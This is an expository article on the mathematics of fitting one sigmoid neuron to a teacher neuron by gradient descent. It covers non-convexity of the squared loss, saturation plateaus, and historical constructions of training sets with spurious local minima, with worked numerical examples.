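# Fitting one sigmoid neuron to another by gradient descent: a non-convex loss that can still be minimized

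## One neuron learning to imitate another

Learning a single neuron by gradient descent is a problem in the mathematical theory of machine learning. A "teacher" neuron has fixed weights. A "student" neuron of the same form starts with different weights and gradually adjusts them until its outputs match the teacher's. Squared error usually measures the mismatch. As a function of the student's weights, it has nearly flat stretches and lacks the bowl shape that optimization theory handles best. Even so, gradient descent provably leads to the teacher for many common kinds of neuron and data. Researchers have been working out when and why since the late 1980s.

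### The neuron, the teacher and the loss

An artificial neuron takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, is called the pre-activation. The neuron outputs σ(w·x), where σ is a fixed function called the activation. Training changes only the weight vector w.

Most of this history concerns sigmoids, which are smooth, strictly increasing, bounded and S-shaped. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and has its steepest slope, 1/4, at z = 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, is the same curve stretched to run from −1 to 1 and squeezed sideways. The error function erf, the integral of a bell curve, also runs from −1 to 1, and theorists like it because its averages over Gaussian inputs have exact formulas. All three level off quickly; the logistic function reaches 0.993 at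 z = 5. By contrast, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), has no upper limit, has a corner at zero, and is exactly flat for every negative z.

Practical neurons usually add a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum. For a finite list of examples, the bias is just the weight of one extra input that always equals 1, so including it changes the formulas little. It can still matter a good deal for the theorems. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, found that learning a ReLU neuron is significantly harder with a bias than without one. The notation here leaves out the bias, as most of the literature does.

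Write v for the teacher's weight vector and w for the student's. The student neuron has access to inputs x and to the teacher's outputs σ(v·x), but not to v itself. The difference between the student's output and the label for one input is the residual. Squaring it, averaging over all the inputs that might occur, and halving gives the population loss:

F(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²]

Here E is the average over the distribution of the inputs. The factor ½ cancels a 2 when we differentiate. Different communities use different names for this model, and *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (2025) lists several, including single-layer networks, teacher-student networks and single-index models.

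The loss F(w) is never negative, and it is zero at w = v. For a sigmoid, v is usually the only zero. If F(w) = 0, then σ(w·x) = σ(v·x) for essentially every input x, and because σ is strictly increasing, w·x = v·x. The vector w − v is therefore perpendicular to essentially every input, so if the inputs span the whole space, w − v must be zero. This argument fails for ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative pre-activation.

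Nobody can compute F exactly without knowing the whole input distribution. What a computer can calculate is the empirical loss, the same quantity averaged over a finite training set of n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

F̂(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The two losses get closer as n grows, but they can have rather different shapes when n is small, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

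### One step downhill

The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the opposite way:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η ∇F(w_t)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. For a single neuron the chain rule gives the gradient explicitly, as in Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*:

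∇F(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ'(w·x) · x]

Each input contributes its residual, times the slope σ' of the activation at the student's current pre-activation, times the input itself.

In a small example, the activation is logistic, the teacher has weights v = (2, −1), and the student starts at w = (0, 0). The only inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which occur equally often.

| Input x | v·x | Teacher's output | Student's output | Residual |
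|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.381 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |

The loss is half the average of the two squared residuals, about 0.0496. The student's pre-activation is 0 on both inputs, so the sigmoid's slope is 1/4 for each. The input (1, 0) contributes −0.381 × 0.25 × (1, 0) = (−0.095, 0) to the gradient, and (1, 1) contributes (−0.058, −0.058). The gradient is their average, (−0.076, −0.029). With a step size of 4, the student moves to (0.306, 0.116), and the loss drops to about 0.0273.

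The student's second weight went up, although the teacher's second weight is −1. The student's output on (1, 1) was too low, and raising either weight would raise it, so the gradient step raised both. The distance between the two weight vectors still fell, from 2.24 to 2.03, but later steps have to bring the second weight back down. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which need not point straight at v.

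Two variants of gradient descent are common. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the average over all inputs with the contribution of a single randomly drawn one, which makes each step quick to compute but noisy. Gradient flow takes the limit of infinitely small steps, which turns the procedure into a differential equation, dw/dt = −∇F(w). Yehudai and Shamir point out that gradient flow is not strictly an algorithm, but that it often approximates gradient descent well and is easier to analyse.

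### What convexity would settle

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Ideally this is a global minimum, where the loss is as low as it gets anywhere. A local minimum is only the lowest point in its neighbourhood, and it is called spurious if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. A stationary point can also be a local maximum or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others (a² − b² has a saddle at the origin). The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) states that, without constraints on the function, one can prove convergence only to some stationary point, and which one depends on where the descent starts.

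Convexity removes the difficulty, because every local minimum of a convex function is global. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) proves the result in a few lines. Let w be a local minimum of a convex function F, and let u be any other point. Move a small fraction γ of the way from w towards u. The value of F there is at least F(w), because w is a local minimum, and at most (1 − γ)F(w) + γF(u), because the graph lies on or below the line. So F(w) ≤ (1 − γ)F(w) + γF(u), which simplifies to F(w) ≤ F(u).

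Any point where a differentiable convex function has zero gradient is a global minimizer. If the function's curvature also lies everywhere between two positive numbers α and B, then gradient descent with step size 1/B multiplies the squared distance to the minimizer by at most 1 − α/B at every step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents this classical result. With α/B = 1/10, a hundred steps reduce the squared distance to less than 1/30,000 of its initial value.

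If the neuron had no activation, so that σ(z) = z, the teacher-student loss would be ½E[((w − v)·x)²]. This is ordinary linear regression, which is convex, so the guarantees above would apply. They don't apply with a sigmoid, because the curve levels off at both ends and makes the loss non-convex. Gradient descent may still succeed, since convexity is sufficient for success but not necessary. A non-convex loss may have no spurious minima, or may have them only in places that gradient descent never reaches, so we have to examine the particular function.

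General theory offers only a fairly weak guarantee instead. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers feedforward networks of any width and any depth L of at least two layers, with any starting point and any data. It proves that if the step sizes are small enough, the smallest squared gradient in the first T steps shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/T^(1/L). This improves on earlier results, which needed very wide networks or special data. But a vanishing gradient could mean that the weights are approaching a global minimum, a spurious one or a saddle, or that they are drifting to infinity as the loss gets ever flatter. Such drift is a real possibility with a bounded activation.

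### Three sources of labels

So far the labels have been the teacher's exact outputs. Much confusion in this subject comes from applying a result proved for one kind of label to another, so it helps to separate three cases.

When a teacher produces the labels without error, y = σ(v·x), the problem is realizable, meaning that some finite weight vector fits every label exactly. With finite weights, a logistic neuron's output can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so a training set containing a label of exactly 1 is not realizable.

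Now suppose the teacher's output is noisy, y = σ(v·x) + ξ, where the random error ξ averages to zero for each input but may otherwise depend on the input. Statisticians call this general setting a generalized linear model. It includes logistic regression, where the label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise. When we expand the square in the population loss ½E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x) − ξ)²], the cross term between ξ and the rest averages to zero, which leaves the noiseless loss plus the constant ½E[ξ²]. The noise therefore raises the whole loss surface by a fixed amount without changing its shape. On a finite training set the cross term cancels only approximately, and usually no neuron fits all the noisy labels.

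Finally, the labels may be arbitrary, with no teacher neuron generating them. Suppose a neuron with one weight must output 0.6 on the input 1 and 0.4 on the input 2. The logistic function exceeds one half only for positive pre-activations, so the first label requires a positive weight and the second a negative one, and no student can fit both. The student then aims to match the best available neuron, whose loss is written OPT. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, define OPT as the lowest population loss among weight vectors of length at most 1, and other authors allow a different maximum length. Without a limit there may be no best neuron, since for a bounded activation the loss can keep decreasing as the weights grow. Learning theorists call this case "agnostic" because the analysis assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs.

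*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a survey of known results that shows how much the source of the labels matters. When a teacher neuron generates the labels, with or without zero-mean noise, an algorithm can get within any chosen error of the best loss in polynomial time, under fairly mild assumptions on the inputs and the activation. When the labels are arbitrary, this goal is out of reach of efficient algorithms even for Gaussian inputs, so researchers settle for a loss within a constant multiple of the best one. Spurious minima also depend on the labels, and the early examples of training sets with many such minima all use labels that no neuron fits.

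### Why study one neuron

Efficient algorithms other than plain gradient descent on the squared loss already exist for the teacher case, so a theory of single neurons is not urgently needed for its own sake. The main reason to study them is to understand large neural networks, which engineers train with gradient methods on non-convex losses, with great success but without a full explanation. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, write that a general global theory for finite nonlinear networks "remains elusive". Most rigorous results rely on special structure, a start near a good solution, or an enormous number of neurons.

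In one popular analysis of very wide networks, the weights barely move during training and the network behaves almost like a linear model. Yehudai and Shamir note that arguments of this type cannot explain how gradient methods learn even one neuron. They argue that anyone hoping to explain gradient descent on complicated networks should first be able to explain it on a single neuron. Frei and colleagues add that the single neuron has two of the most common obstacles in the analysis of deep networks, non-convexity and activations with corners such as ReLU.

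The teacher also serves as an experimental control. When a large network trains badly, it may be because no setting of its weights would do well, there are too few data, or gradient descent got stuck. With a teacher and the population loss, a perfect weight vector exists by construction and there is no shortage of data, so any failure is due to gradient descent.

A single neuron is the smallest network in which the puzzle of non-convex training appears, and it is simple enough that one can write down the loss and differentiate it by hand. What it can reveal is limited, because it has no hidden layers and no other neurons to share the work. Adding even one more neuron makes the mathematics much harder. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, describe the single-neuron case as "relatively well-understood", but the case they study, with two student neurons and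 two teachers, lacked a complete account of its stationary points before their work.

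## The slope and curvature of the loss

Gradient descent responds only to the slope of the loss, whereas convexity depends on its curvature. For a single neuron, both follow from the chain rule in a few lines. Take one input x with label y, and write z = w·x for the student's pre-activation. The loss on this input depends on the weights only through z:

ℓ(z) = ½(σ(z) − y)²

Differentiating once, and then again with the product rule, gives

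ℓ'(z) = (σ(z) − y) σ'(z)

ℓ''(z) = σ'(z)² + (σ(z) − y) σ''(z)

A small change in the weight w_j changes z by x_j times as much, so each derivative with respect to a weight brings in one input coordinate. The slope in w_j is ℓ'(z)x_j, and the second derivative in w_j and w_k is ℓ''(z)x_j x_k. With a teacher's label, y = σ(v·x), averaging the slopes over the inputs gives back the gradient used earlier, E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ'(w·x) x]. Averaging the second derivatives gives the Hessian, a d × d matrix in which xxᵀ stands for the matrix with entries x_j x_k:

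∇²F(w) = E[(σ'(w·x)² + (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ''(w·x)) xxᵀ]

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2017) uses the same Hessian, doubled because its loss has no factor of ½. Its labels are noisy, as in logistic regression, but the noise only adds a constant to the population loss, so it doesn't change the population Hessian. On a finite training set, the formula for the Hessian still contains the actual labels.

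The curvature along a direction u is the average of ℓ''(w·x)(u·x)². The loss is convex exactly when this average is nonnegative for every w and u. Since (u·x)² is never negative, the average can be negative only if ℓ'' is negative for some inputs. A neuron without an activation has σ' = 1 and σ'' = 0, so ℓ'' is always 1 and linear regression is convex.

### A bounded loss cannot be convex

We can prove that the sigmoid loss is not convex without using second derivatives. A logistic neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so F lies between 0 and ½ for all weights. But a bounded convex function on the whole real line must be constant. ProofWiki's *Differentiable Bounded Convex Real Function is Constant* proves this from the fact that a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. If the slope were positive anywhere, the tangent at that point would rise without limit to the right,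 and the function would have to rise with it. A negative slope would cause the same problem on the left, so the slope must be zero everywhere. Since F is not constant, it is not convex.

On the straight line through v and any weight vector with positive loss, F is bounded but not constant, since it is zero at v. Hence F is not convex. The proof also covers tanh and erf, as well as noisy or arbitrary labels if they are bounded and the loss is not constant. ReLU needs a different argument because its loss is unbounded. With input 1 and teacher weight 1, the ReLU loss is ½ for every negative w and starts to fall at w = 0. A convex function cannot decrease after being constant on an interval, so this loss is not convex either.

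### Where the curvature turns negative

The proof leaves open where convexity fails. In the formula for ℓ'', the term σ'(z)² is never negative, so any downward bend must come from the residual multiplied by σ''(z). The logistic function has σ' = σ(1 − σ), a formula that the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses to compute the slope from the output alone. Differentiating again gives σ'' = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is positive at negative pre-activations and negative at positive ones. The sign of the residual term therefore depends on two things:

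| | Student's output too low | Student's output too high |
|---|---|---|
| Negative pre-activation | negative | positive |
| Positive pre-activation | positive | negative |

In the two negative cases, correcting the error moves the student from a flat end of the sigmoid towards its steep middle. At first the loss falls faster and faster, so its curvature is negative. In the two positive cases, the student moves towards a flat end, and the loss falls more and more slowly.

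The residual term also has to outweigh σ'². |σ''| never exceeds about 0.1, a bound that *AGGLIO* (2021), a paper on optimizing locally convex functions, uses to analyze noiseless sigmoid labels. Near z = 0, σ'' is close to zero and σ'² is close to its maximum of 1/16, so the curvature is positive whatever the residual. Far from zero, σ'² shrinks like e^(−2|z|) but σ'' only like e^(−|z|), so the residual term dominates unless the residual is also tiny.

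Different inputs can contribute curvature of opposite signs at the same weights. Take the teacher v = (2, −1) with the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) again, and put the student at w = (−3, 4). Its pre-activation on (1, 1) is 1, the same as the teacher's, so the residual there is zero and ℓ'' is 0.039. On (1, 0) the student's pre-activation is −3 and its output is much too low, which makes ℓ'' equal to −0.032. If we vary only the second weight, the first input has no effect. The loss has zero slope and curvature 0.019, so the student is at a minimum along that direction. If we move along (1, −1), the pre-activation on (1, 1) doesn't change, and the loss has curvature −0.008 per unit of distance squared. The slope is also negative, so the loss falls faster as the student moves that way.

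At w = v all the residuals vanish and the Hessian reduces to E[σ'(v·x)² xxᵀ]. The curvature along a direction u is the average of σ'(v·x)²(u·x)², which is positive for every u if the inputs span the space. So the loss is convex near v, the teacher's weights. Mei and colleagues give a radius for this neighbourhood. Because ℓ'' can change only at a limited rate as w moves, there is a ball around v in which the smallest curvature is at least half its value at v. The radius they can guarantee shrinks as the allowed weights grow, since larger weights push more inputs into the flat ends of the sigmoid. This argument requires all the residuals to vanish at one point, so it does not apply when no neuron fits the labels exactly.

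### One input and one weight

With a single weight and the single input 1, the loss is just a curve, F(w) = ½(σ(w) − σ(v))². Write s = σ(w) for the student's output and p = σ(v) for the teacher's. The formula for the curvature becomes

F''(w) = s(1 − s) · (−3s² + 2(1 + p)s − p)

Because s(1 − s) is positive, F'' has the same sign as the quadratic. The quadratic is non-negative between its roots, s = (1 + p ± √(1 − p + p²))/3, and negative outside them.

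If the teacher weight is 0, then p = ½ and the roots are 0.211 and 0.789. Converting these outputs back to weights with w = ln(s/(1 − s)) gives ±ln(2 + √3), or about ±1.32, and the loss is convex only between these two weights. In this case F(w) = 1/8 − σ'(w)/2. The slope of the logistic function, σ', is bell-shaped, so the loss is an upside-down bell that curves upward in the middle and becomes nearly level on each side.

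If the teacher weight v is 2, the loss is convex for student weights between −0.79 and 2.79. For any v, the midpoint of this interval is v/2. As v grows, the left end approaches −ln 2, about −0.69, and the right end approaches v + ln 2. The loss is therefore still convex at a student weight somewhat below v, but not at one that exceeds a large v by more than about 0.7.

These are the values at several points for teacher weight 2:

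| Student weight w | Loss | Gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.388 | −0.00004 | −0.00004 |
| −6 | 0.386 | −0.0022 | −0.0021 |
| −2 | 0.290 | −0.080 | −0.050 |
| −0.79 | 0.162 | −0.122 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.073 | −0.095 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.0068 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |

The slope is steepest at −0.79, where the curvature changes sign. To the left of that point, a student moving right picks up speed.

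This curve is not convex, but it is quasi-convex, a weaker property that often suffices in optimization. A loss is quasi-convex if the set of weights whose loss is below any given level is convex. With one weight, this means that the loss falls until it reaches the minimum and rises afterwards. With two weights, the loss can fail to be quasi-convex. *Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) gives an example with a logistic teacher of weights (1, 1) and the inputs (0, −ln 4) and (−ln 4, 0). The teacher's output is 1/5 on both. With the factor ½ included, the loss is 0.0085 at w = (3, 1) and at (1, 3), but 0.0100 at (2, 2), halfway between them.

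The one-input calculation explains the ridge, because each input in this example involves only one weight and the loss is therefore a sum of two one-input losses. When the teacher's pre-activation is −ln 4, about −1.39, a one-input loss is convex only where the student's pre-activation is between −2.26 and 0.87. At (2, 2) both of the student's pre-activations are −2.77, outside this range, so both losses curve downwards there.

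### Saturation and escape times

The table also shows how flat the loss becomes far from the teacher. Each input's contribution to the gradient contains the factor σ'(w·x), which is roughly e^(−|w·x|) when |w·x| is large. At w = −6 the student outputs 0.002 when it should output 0.881, which is close to the largest possible error. But the gradient there is −0.0022, about 44 times smaller in magnitude than at w = 0, where the error is less than half as large.

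Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, point out that for a single nonzero input, the squared loss flattens as |w·x| grows for any bounded activation with finitely many maxima and minima, not just the logistic function. They contrast this with cross-entropy, the usual loss for the logistic function, which for one neuron flattens out only at its global minimum. With many inputs the gradient can stay larger, because an input nearly perpendicular to w has a small pre-activation, and Gaussian inputs are spread widely enough that some are always nearly perpendicular to w.

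The slope of a sigmoid is never exactly zero, even when the neuron saturates. Hazan and colleagues use the lower bound σ'(w·x) ≥ e^(−W)/4, which holds when the inputs have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most W. The bound is positive for every W but shrinks exponentially as W grows. A step function would be worse because its gradient is exactly zero and gives no information about which way to move. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) notes this problem for piecewise flat activations in general.

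To find out how long a student spends on a plateau, we can use gradient flow. In the one-input example the weight moves at speed

dw/dt = (σ(v) − σ(w)) σ'(w)

so the time to get from a to b is the integral of 1/[(σ(v) − σ(w))σ'(w)] from a to b. The integral has a closed form, and for teacher weight 2 it gives these times:

| Start | End | Gradient-flow time |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | about 25,000 |
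| −6 | 0 | about 480 |
| 0 | 1.9 | about 160 |
| 1.9 | 1.99 | about 200 |
| 6 | 2.1 | about 3,900 |

Far to the left, both σ(w) and σ'(w) are close to e^w, so the weight moves at a speed of about σ(v)e^w and takes about e^(−a)/σ(v) to escape from a starting value a. Starting one unit further left multiplies the escape time by e, about 2.7. About 98% of the 25,000 time units needed to escape from −10 pass before the weight reaches −6.

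The plateau on the right takes longer to leave than the one on the left at the same distance from zero. A student at 6 outputs 0.998, only 0.117 above the teacher, so the gradient is the product of a small slope and a small residual. The loss there is also low, so the delay does less harm. Near the teacher, training is slow because the curvature is low. At w = 2 the curvature is σ'(2)² = 0.011, so the remaining distance falls by a factor of e only about every 91 time units. For a teacher weight of 5, this takes about 22,600 time units. A saturated teacher therefore makes the end of training slow even though the loss is convex there.

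One step of gradient descent with step size η covers roughly η units of gradient-flow time, as long as the steps are not too large. With η = 4, the student takes a little over 120 steps to get from −6 to 0, and more than 6,000 to get there from −10. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that gradient descent with step size 1 behaved much like gradient flow on a saturated one-dimensional problem.

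The same paper also finds that, for target outputs near the activation's upper limit, a function that approaches the limit faster trains more efficiently. The logistic function, which approaches its limit at the rate e^(−z), therefore trains more efficiently on these targets than a function that approaches at the rate 1/z, even though the slower function has a larger slope at a given large z. This is because the logistic function has the larger slope at the same output. When its output is 0.01 below the limit, the logistic function has a slope of about 0.01, whereas a function whose gap to the limit is 1/z has already reached z = 100, where its slope is 0.0001.

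Saturation compounds in deep networks. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* explains that every sigmoid layer multiplies the gradient passing back through it by σ', which is at most 1/4, so the early layers may receive almost no gradient. A single neuron has only one such factor. Larger networks can also have plateaus for reasons unrelated to saturation. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) discusses plateaus in tanh networks that arise when the weights approach values at which a smaller network could compute the same function, for example when two neurons become copies of each other. A single neuron fitted to a teacher has no other neuron in its own network to duplicate.

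### Negative curvature, flatness and spurious minima

Negative curvature, flatness and spurious local minima affect gradient descent differently, though people often confuse them when they call a loss "non-convex". Negative curvature means a negative second derivative in some direction, flatness means a small first derivative, and a spurious local minimum is a point where gradient descent can stop permanently.

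With teacher weight 2, the loss at student weight w = −2 has negative curvature, −0.050, but its gradient is −0.080, almost as large in magnitude as at w = 0. The negative curvature helps gradient descent here, because the gradient grows in magnitude as the student moves towards the teacher. It also rules out a local minimum at w = −2, since the curvature at a minimum cannot be negative.

At w = −10 the loss is flat and has negative curvature, but it can also be flat where its curvature is positive. When the teacher's weight is 5, the curvature at the minimum is only 0.000044, so the loss around the minimum is very flat but still convex.

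The one-input loss has no spurious minimum. Its gradient, (σ(w) − σ(v))σ'(w), is zero only at w = v because σ' is always positive. Auer and colleagues proved that there are also no spurious minima with many inputs and weights, provided the teacher's labels are exact and the activation is increasing.

A plateau can nevertheless look like a minimum during gradient descent. A student that starts at −10 moves to about −9.96 in the first 1,000 time units, and its loss of about 0.388 changes only in the sixth decimal place. Someone who stopped there might conclude that the student was stuck for good, although it would pass 0 about 24,000 time units later.

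The loss can also be flat where the student is doing well. Teaching notes from FAU, a university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, illustrate slow learning with one neuron, input 1 and a desired output of 0. If the student starts with an output near 1, the loss is close to its highest possible value, but σ' is small, so training starts very slowly. The gradient also vanishes as the output approaches 0. No finite weight produces an output of exactly 0, so this loss, ½σ(w)², has no minimum. Once the output is small, gradient flow moves the weight towards minus infinity at a speed of about e^(2w), so after a million time units the weight has reached only about −7 and the loss is around 0.00000025.

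## 1989 to 2002: training sets with many local minima

A saturated student eventually leaves its plateau if a teacher produced the labels. In the late 1980s many researchers held the stronger belief that gradient descent could not get stuck on any training set if the network had no hidden neurons. A single neuron is the simplest such network.

The belief that a single sigmoid neuron has no spurious local minima had some basis. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, popularized back-propagation, which computes a network's gradient layer by layer and reduces to the chain rule for one neuron. They pointed out that with linear activations and no hidden neurons the error surface is a bowl with one minimum, and that hidden neurons bring a danger of local minima. A single sigmoid neuron falls between these cases because its activation is nonlinear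 but it has no hidden neurons. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, reported the belief as "folk knowledge", based on the rough argument that the problem resembles linear least squares. Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, had already called a similar belief a "widespread misconception".

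The resemblance no longer holds when we sum the loss over more than one example. The training loss has one term per example, and different terms may have their minima at different weights. A linear neuron's terms are all convex, so their sum is too, but a sigmoid neuron's terms are not convex, and their sum can have several local minima.

### Separable classes that the neuron gets wrong

Much of the early work used neurons to sort inputs into two classes. A tanh neuron classifies an input by the sign of its output. Two classes are linearly separable if some weight vector classifies every input correctly. The perceptron, an older neuron with a hard threshold and a simple correction rule, always finds such weights when they exist, and many people expected back-propagation to do at least as well.

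Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed separable training sets on which gradient descent can do worse than the perceptron algorithm. On one set, the squared loss has a single minimum, where the neuron misclassifies some of the inputs, so gradient descent is certain to fail. Another set has only four two-dimensional vectors, but its loss has a local minimum that gradient descent reaches from a large region of starting points. The paper also shows that networks with hidden layers can fail on separable data in the same way.

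The neuron with the lowest loss can misclassify inputs even when another neuron classifies them all correctly, because of the choice of labels. A logistic neuron never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Rumelhart and colleagues typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead, which correspond to −0.8 and 0.8 for tanh. The squared loss then counts an output of 0.99 as an error, although it is on the correct side.

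Suppose a tanh neuron has one input x, a weight w and a bias b. The training set has one example at x = 0 with label −0.8, a hundred at x = 1 with label 0.8, and a hundred more at x = 10 with label 0.8. The neuron with w = 2 and b = −1 separates the classes. Any separating neuron has a negative pre-activation at x = 0, and it needs a pre-activation of 1.1 at x = 1 to output 0.8 there. Because the pre-activation is linear in x, it must then be above 11 at x = 10, where the output is practically 1. The squared error is 0.04 on each of the hundred examples at x = 10, or 4 in total, and no other separating neuron does noticeably better. A neuron with w = 0 and b = 1.1 always outputs 0.8. It misclassifies the example at x = 0, but its total error is only 1.6² = 2.56. One of Wittner and Denker's constructions works on the same principle, using many pairs of vectors that all agree on the same weights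 to outweigh a single vector that doesn't fit them.

If the labels are exactly −1 and 1, no output can overshoot them, and scaling up a separating weight vector brings the loss as close to zero as we like. Sontag and Sussmann note that the earlier counterexample of Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1988), in *Gradient descent fails to separate*, depends on labels strictly between these limits. Gradient descent can still go wrong when the labels are −1 and 1, as Wittner and Denker proved with only two training vectors.

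Their effect is easy to reproduce with a tanh neuron and the inputs (−4, 1) and (1, 0), both with label 1. The weights (0.5, 3) classify both correctly. A student that starts at (2, 2) has a pre-activation of −6 on (−4, 1), so its output is almost exactly −1, the worst possible answer. But the neuron is so saturated there that the residual times the slope is only about 0.00005 in size. On (1, 0) the output is 0.964, and the residual times the slope is 0.0025 in size, about fifty times as large. The gradient therefore mostly reflects the input that the neuron already classifies correctly, and the first weight grows. This makes the pre-activation on (−4, 1) more negative and weakens that input's influence further. Under gradient flow the first weight grows forever, the second never gets past about 2.01, and the student never classifies (−4, 1) correctly. Its loss levels off far above zero,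 even though there is no local minimum here.

### A loss that ignores overshooting

These failures can be avoided while keeping the sigmoid. *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1991) changes the loss so that an output beyond its target adds nothing to it. If the classes are separable and there are no hidden neurons, this loss has no spurious minima, and gradient flow reaches separating weights in finite time from any starting point. In a March 1989 Usenet post, *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, Sontag suggested cut-offs such as 0.75 and 0.25 for a logistic neuron, so that an output above 0.75 counts as perfect when the target is 1, and an output below 0.25 counts as perfect when the target is 0.

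We can see in a few lines why spurious minima disappear. Take a tanh neuron, and flip the sign of every input in the negative class along with its label, which changes nothing because tanh is odd. Every example now has the same positive target b, and some vector u has a positive weighted sum u·x with every input. An example whose output is below b pushes the weights in the direction

(b − tanh(w·x)) · tanh'(w·x) · x

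and an example whose output is at or above b does not push at all. Each push has a positive component along u, because all three of b − tanh(w·x), the slope and u·x are positive. The pushes therefore cannot cancel. The gradient is zero only when no output is below b, and then the loss is zero and every input is on the correct side.

With the ordinary squared loss, an example whose output overshoots its label pushes the weights backwards, which can cancel the pushes from other examples. The input (1, 0) in the previous example instead pushes the weights forwards, towards a label that the output can never reach. With a cut-off of 0.5 for tanh, its output of 0.964 would exert no push, so the student at (2, 2) would move along (−4, 1), the direction that corrects its mistake, though it would still start slowly because of saturation.

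Wittner and Denker used a different condition on the loss. They proved that gradient descent reaches separating weights if the loss never pushes an example in the wrong direction, pushes with at least some fixed strength while the example is misclassified, and is bounded below. Cross-entropy meets this condition. The squared loss with a sigmoid does not, even with a cut-off, because the push on a badly misclassified example fades to zero. Sontag and Sussmann's theorem shows that this fading is harmless for separable data when the loss does not penalize overshooting.

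Bad local minima can remain even with the cut-off if the classes are not separable. A linear neuron with the same kind of loss has none, whether or not the data are separable, so the bad minima come from the sigmoid.

### 125 examples with contradictory labels

Earlier constructions of spurious minima used real-valued inputs. In 1989, Sontag and Sussmann wanted an example whose input coordinates and labels are all −1 or 1, since such data were common in practice. They used a tanh neuron with five weights and no bias. Their training set has 125 examples but only 11 different input vectors, and every label is 1.

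Five of the vectors have −1 in two places and 1 in the other three. The −1s are in places 4 and 5, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 4, and 1 and 5. Each of these vectors occurs 15 times, and its negative occurs once, also with label 1. The remaining 45 examples are copies of (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The printed list gives this vector as all ones, but the proof requires its negative. With the printed sign, these examples would agree with the others instead of opposing them.

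The labels contradict each other. Because tanh is odd, the neuron's output on −a is the negative of its output on a, so fitting an example −a with label 1 requires an output of −1 on a. For each of the five vectors, fifteen examples require an output of 1 and one requires −1. The best compromise is an output of 14/16 = 0.875, which the neuron gives at a pre-activation of ½ ln 15, or about 1.35.

To find the minima, Sontag and Sussmann replaced each weight w_j by ξ_j = e^(2w_j). The squared error of a tanh neuron with label 1 is

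(tanh(z) − 1)² = 4/(1 + e^(2z))²

and when every coordinate of a is 1 or −1, the quantity u = e^(2w·a) is just a product of the ξ_j and their reciprocals. The exponentials disappear, and the error becomes a ratio of polynomials. If p examples have input a and q have input −a, they contribute

4(p + qu²)/(1 + u)²

The derivative of this expression with respect to u has the same sign as qu − p, so the expression falls until u = p/q and then rises. Its lowest value is 4pq/(p + q), which is 3.75 for p = 15 and q = 1.

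The five vectors are linearly independent, so exactly one weight vector, with every weight equal to ½ ln 15, gives the best compromise on all five. If the training set had only these 80 examples, this would be the only minimum, with a total error of 5 × 3.75 = 18.75.

Adding the 45 copies of (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1) requires an output of −1 on the all-ones vector. At these weights, the pre-activation on that vector is 5 × 1.35, or about 6.8, so the output is almost exactly 1. The neuron therefore has nearly the largest possible error on each of the 45 examples, for a total of about 180. But it is also saturated on them, and their gradient is so small that adding them moves the minimum by only a few thousandths. It remains a local minimum, although it is now far from the best one.

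| Weights | Error on the first 80 examples | Error on the other 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.35, 1.35, 1.35, 1.35, 1.35) | 18.75 | 180 | 199 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| (1.35, 1.35, 1.35, −7, −7) | 19 | 0 | 19 |

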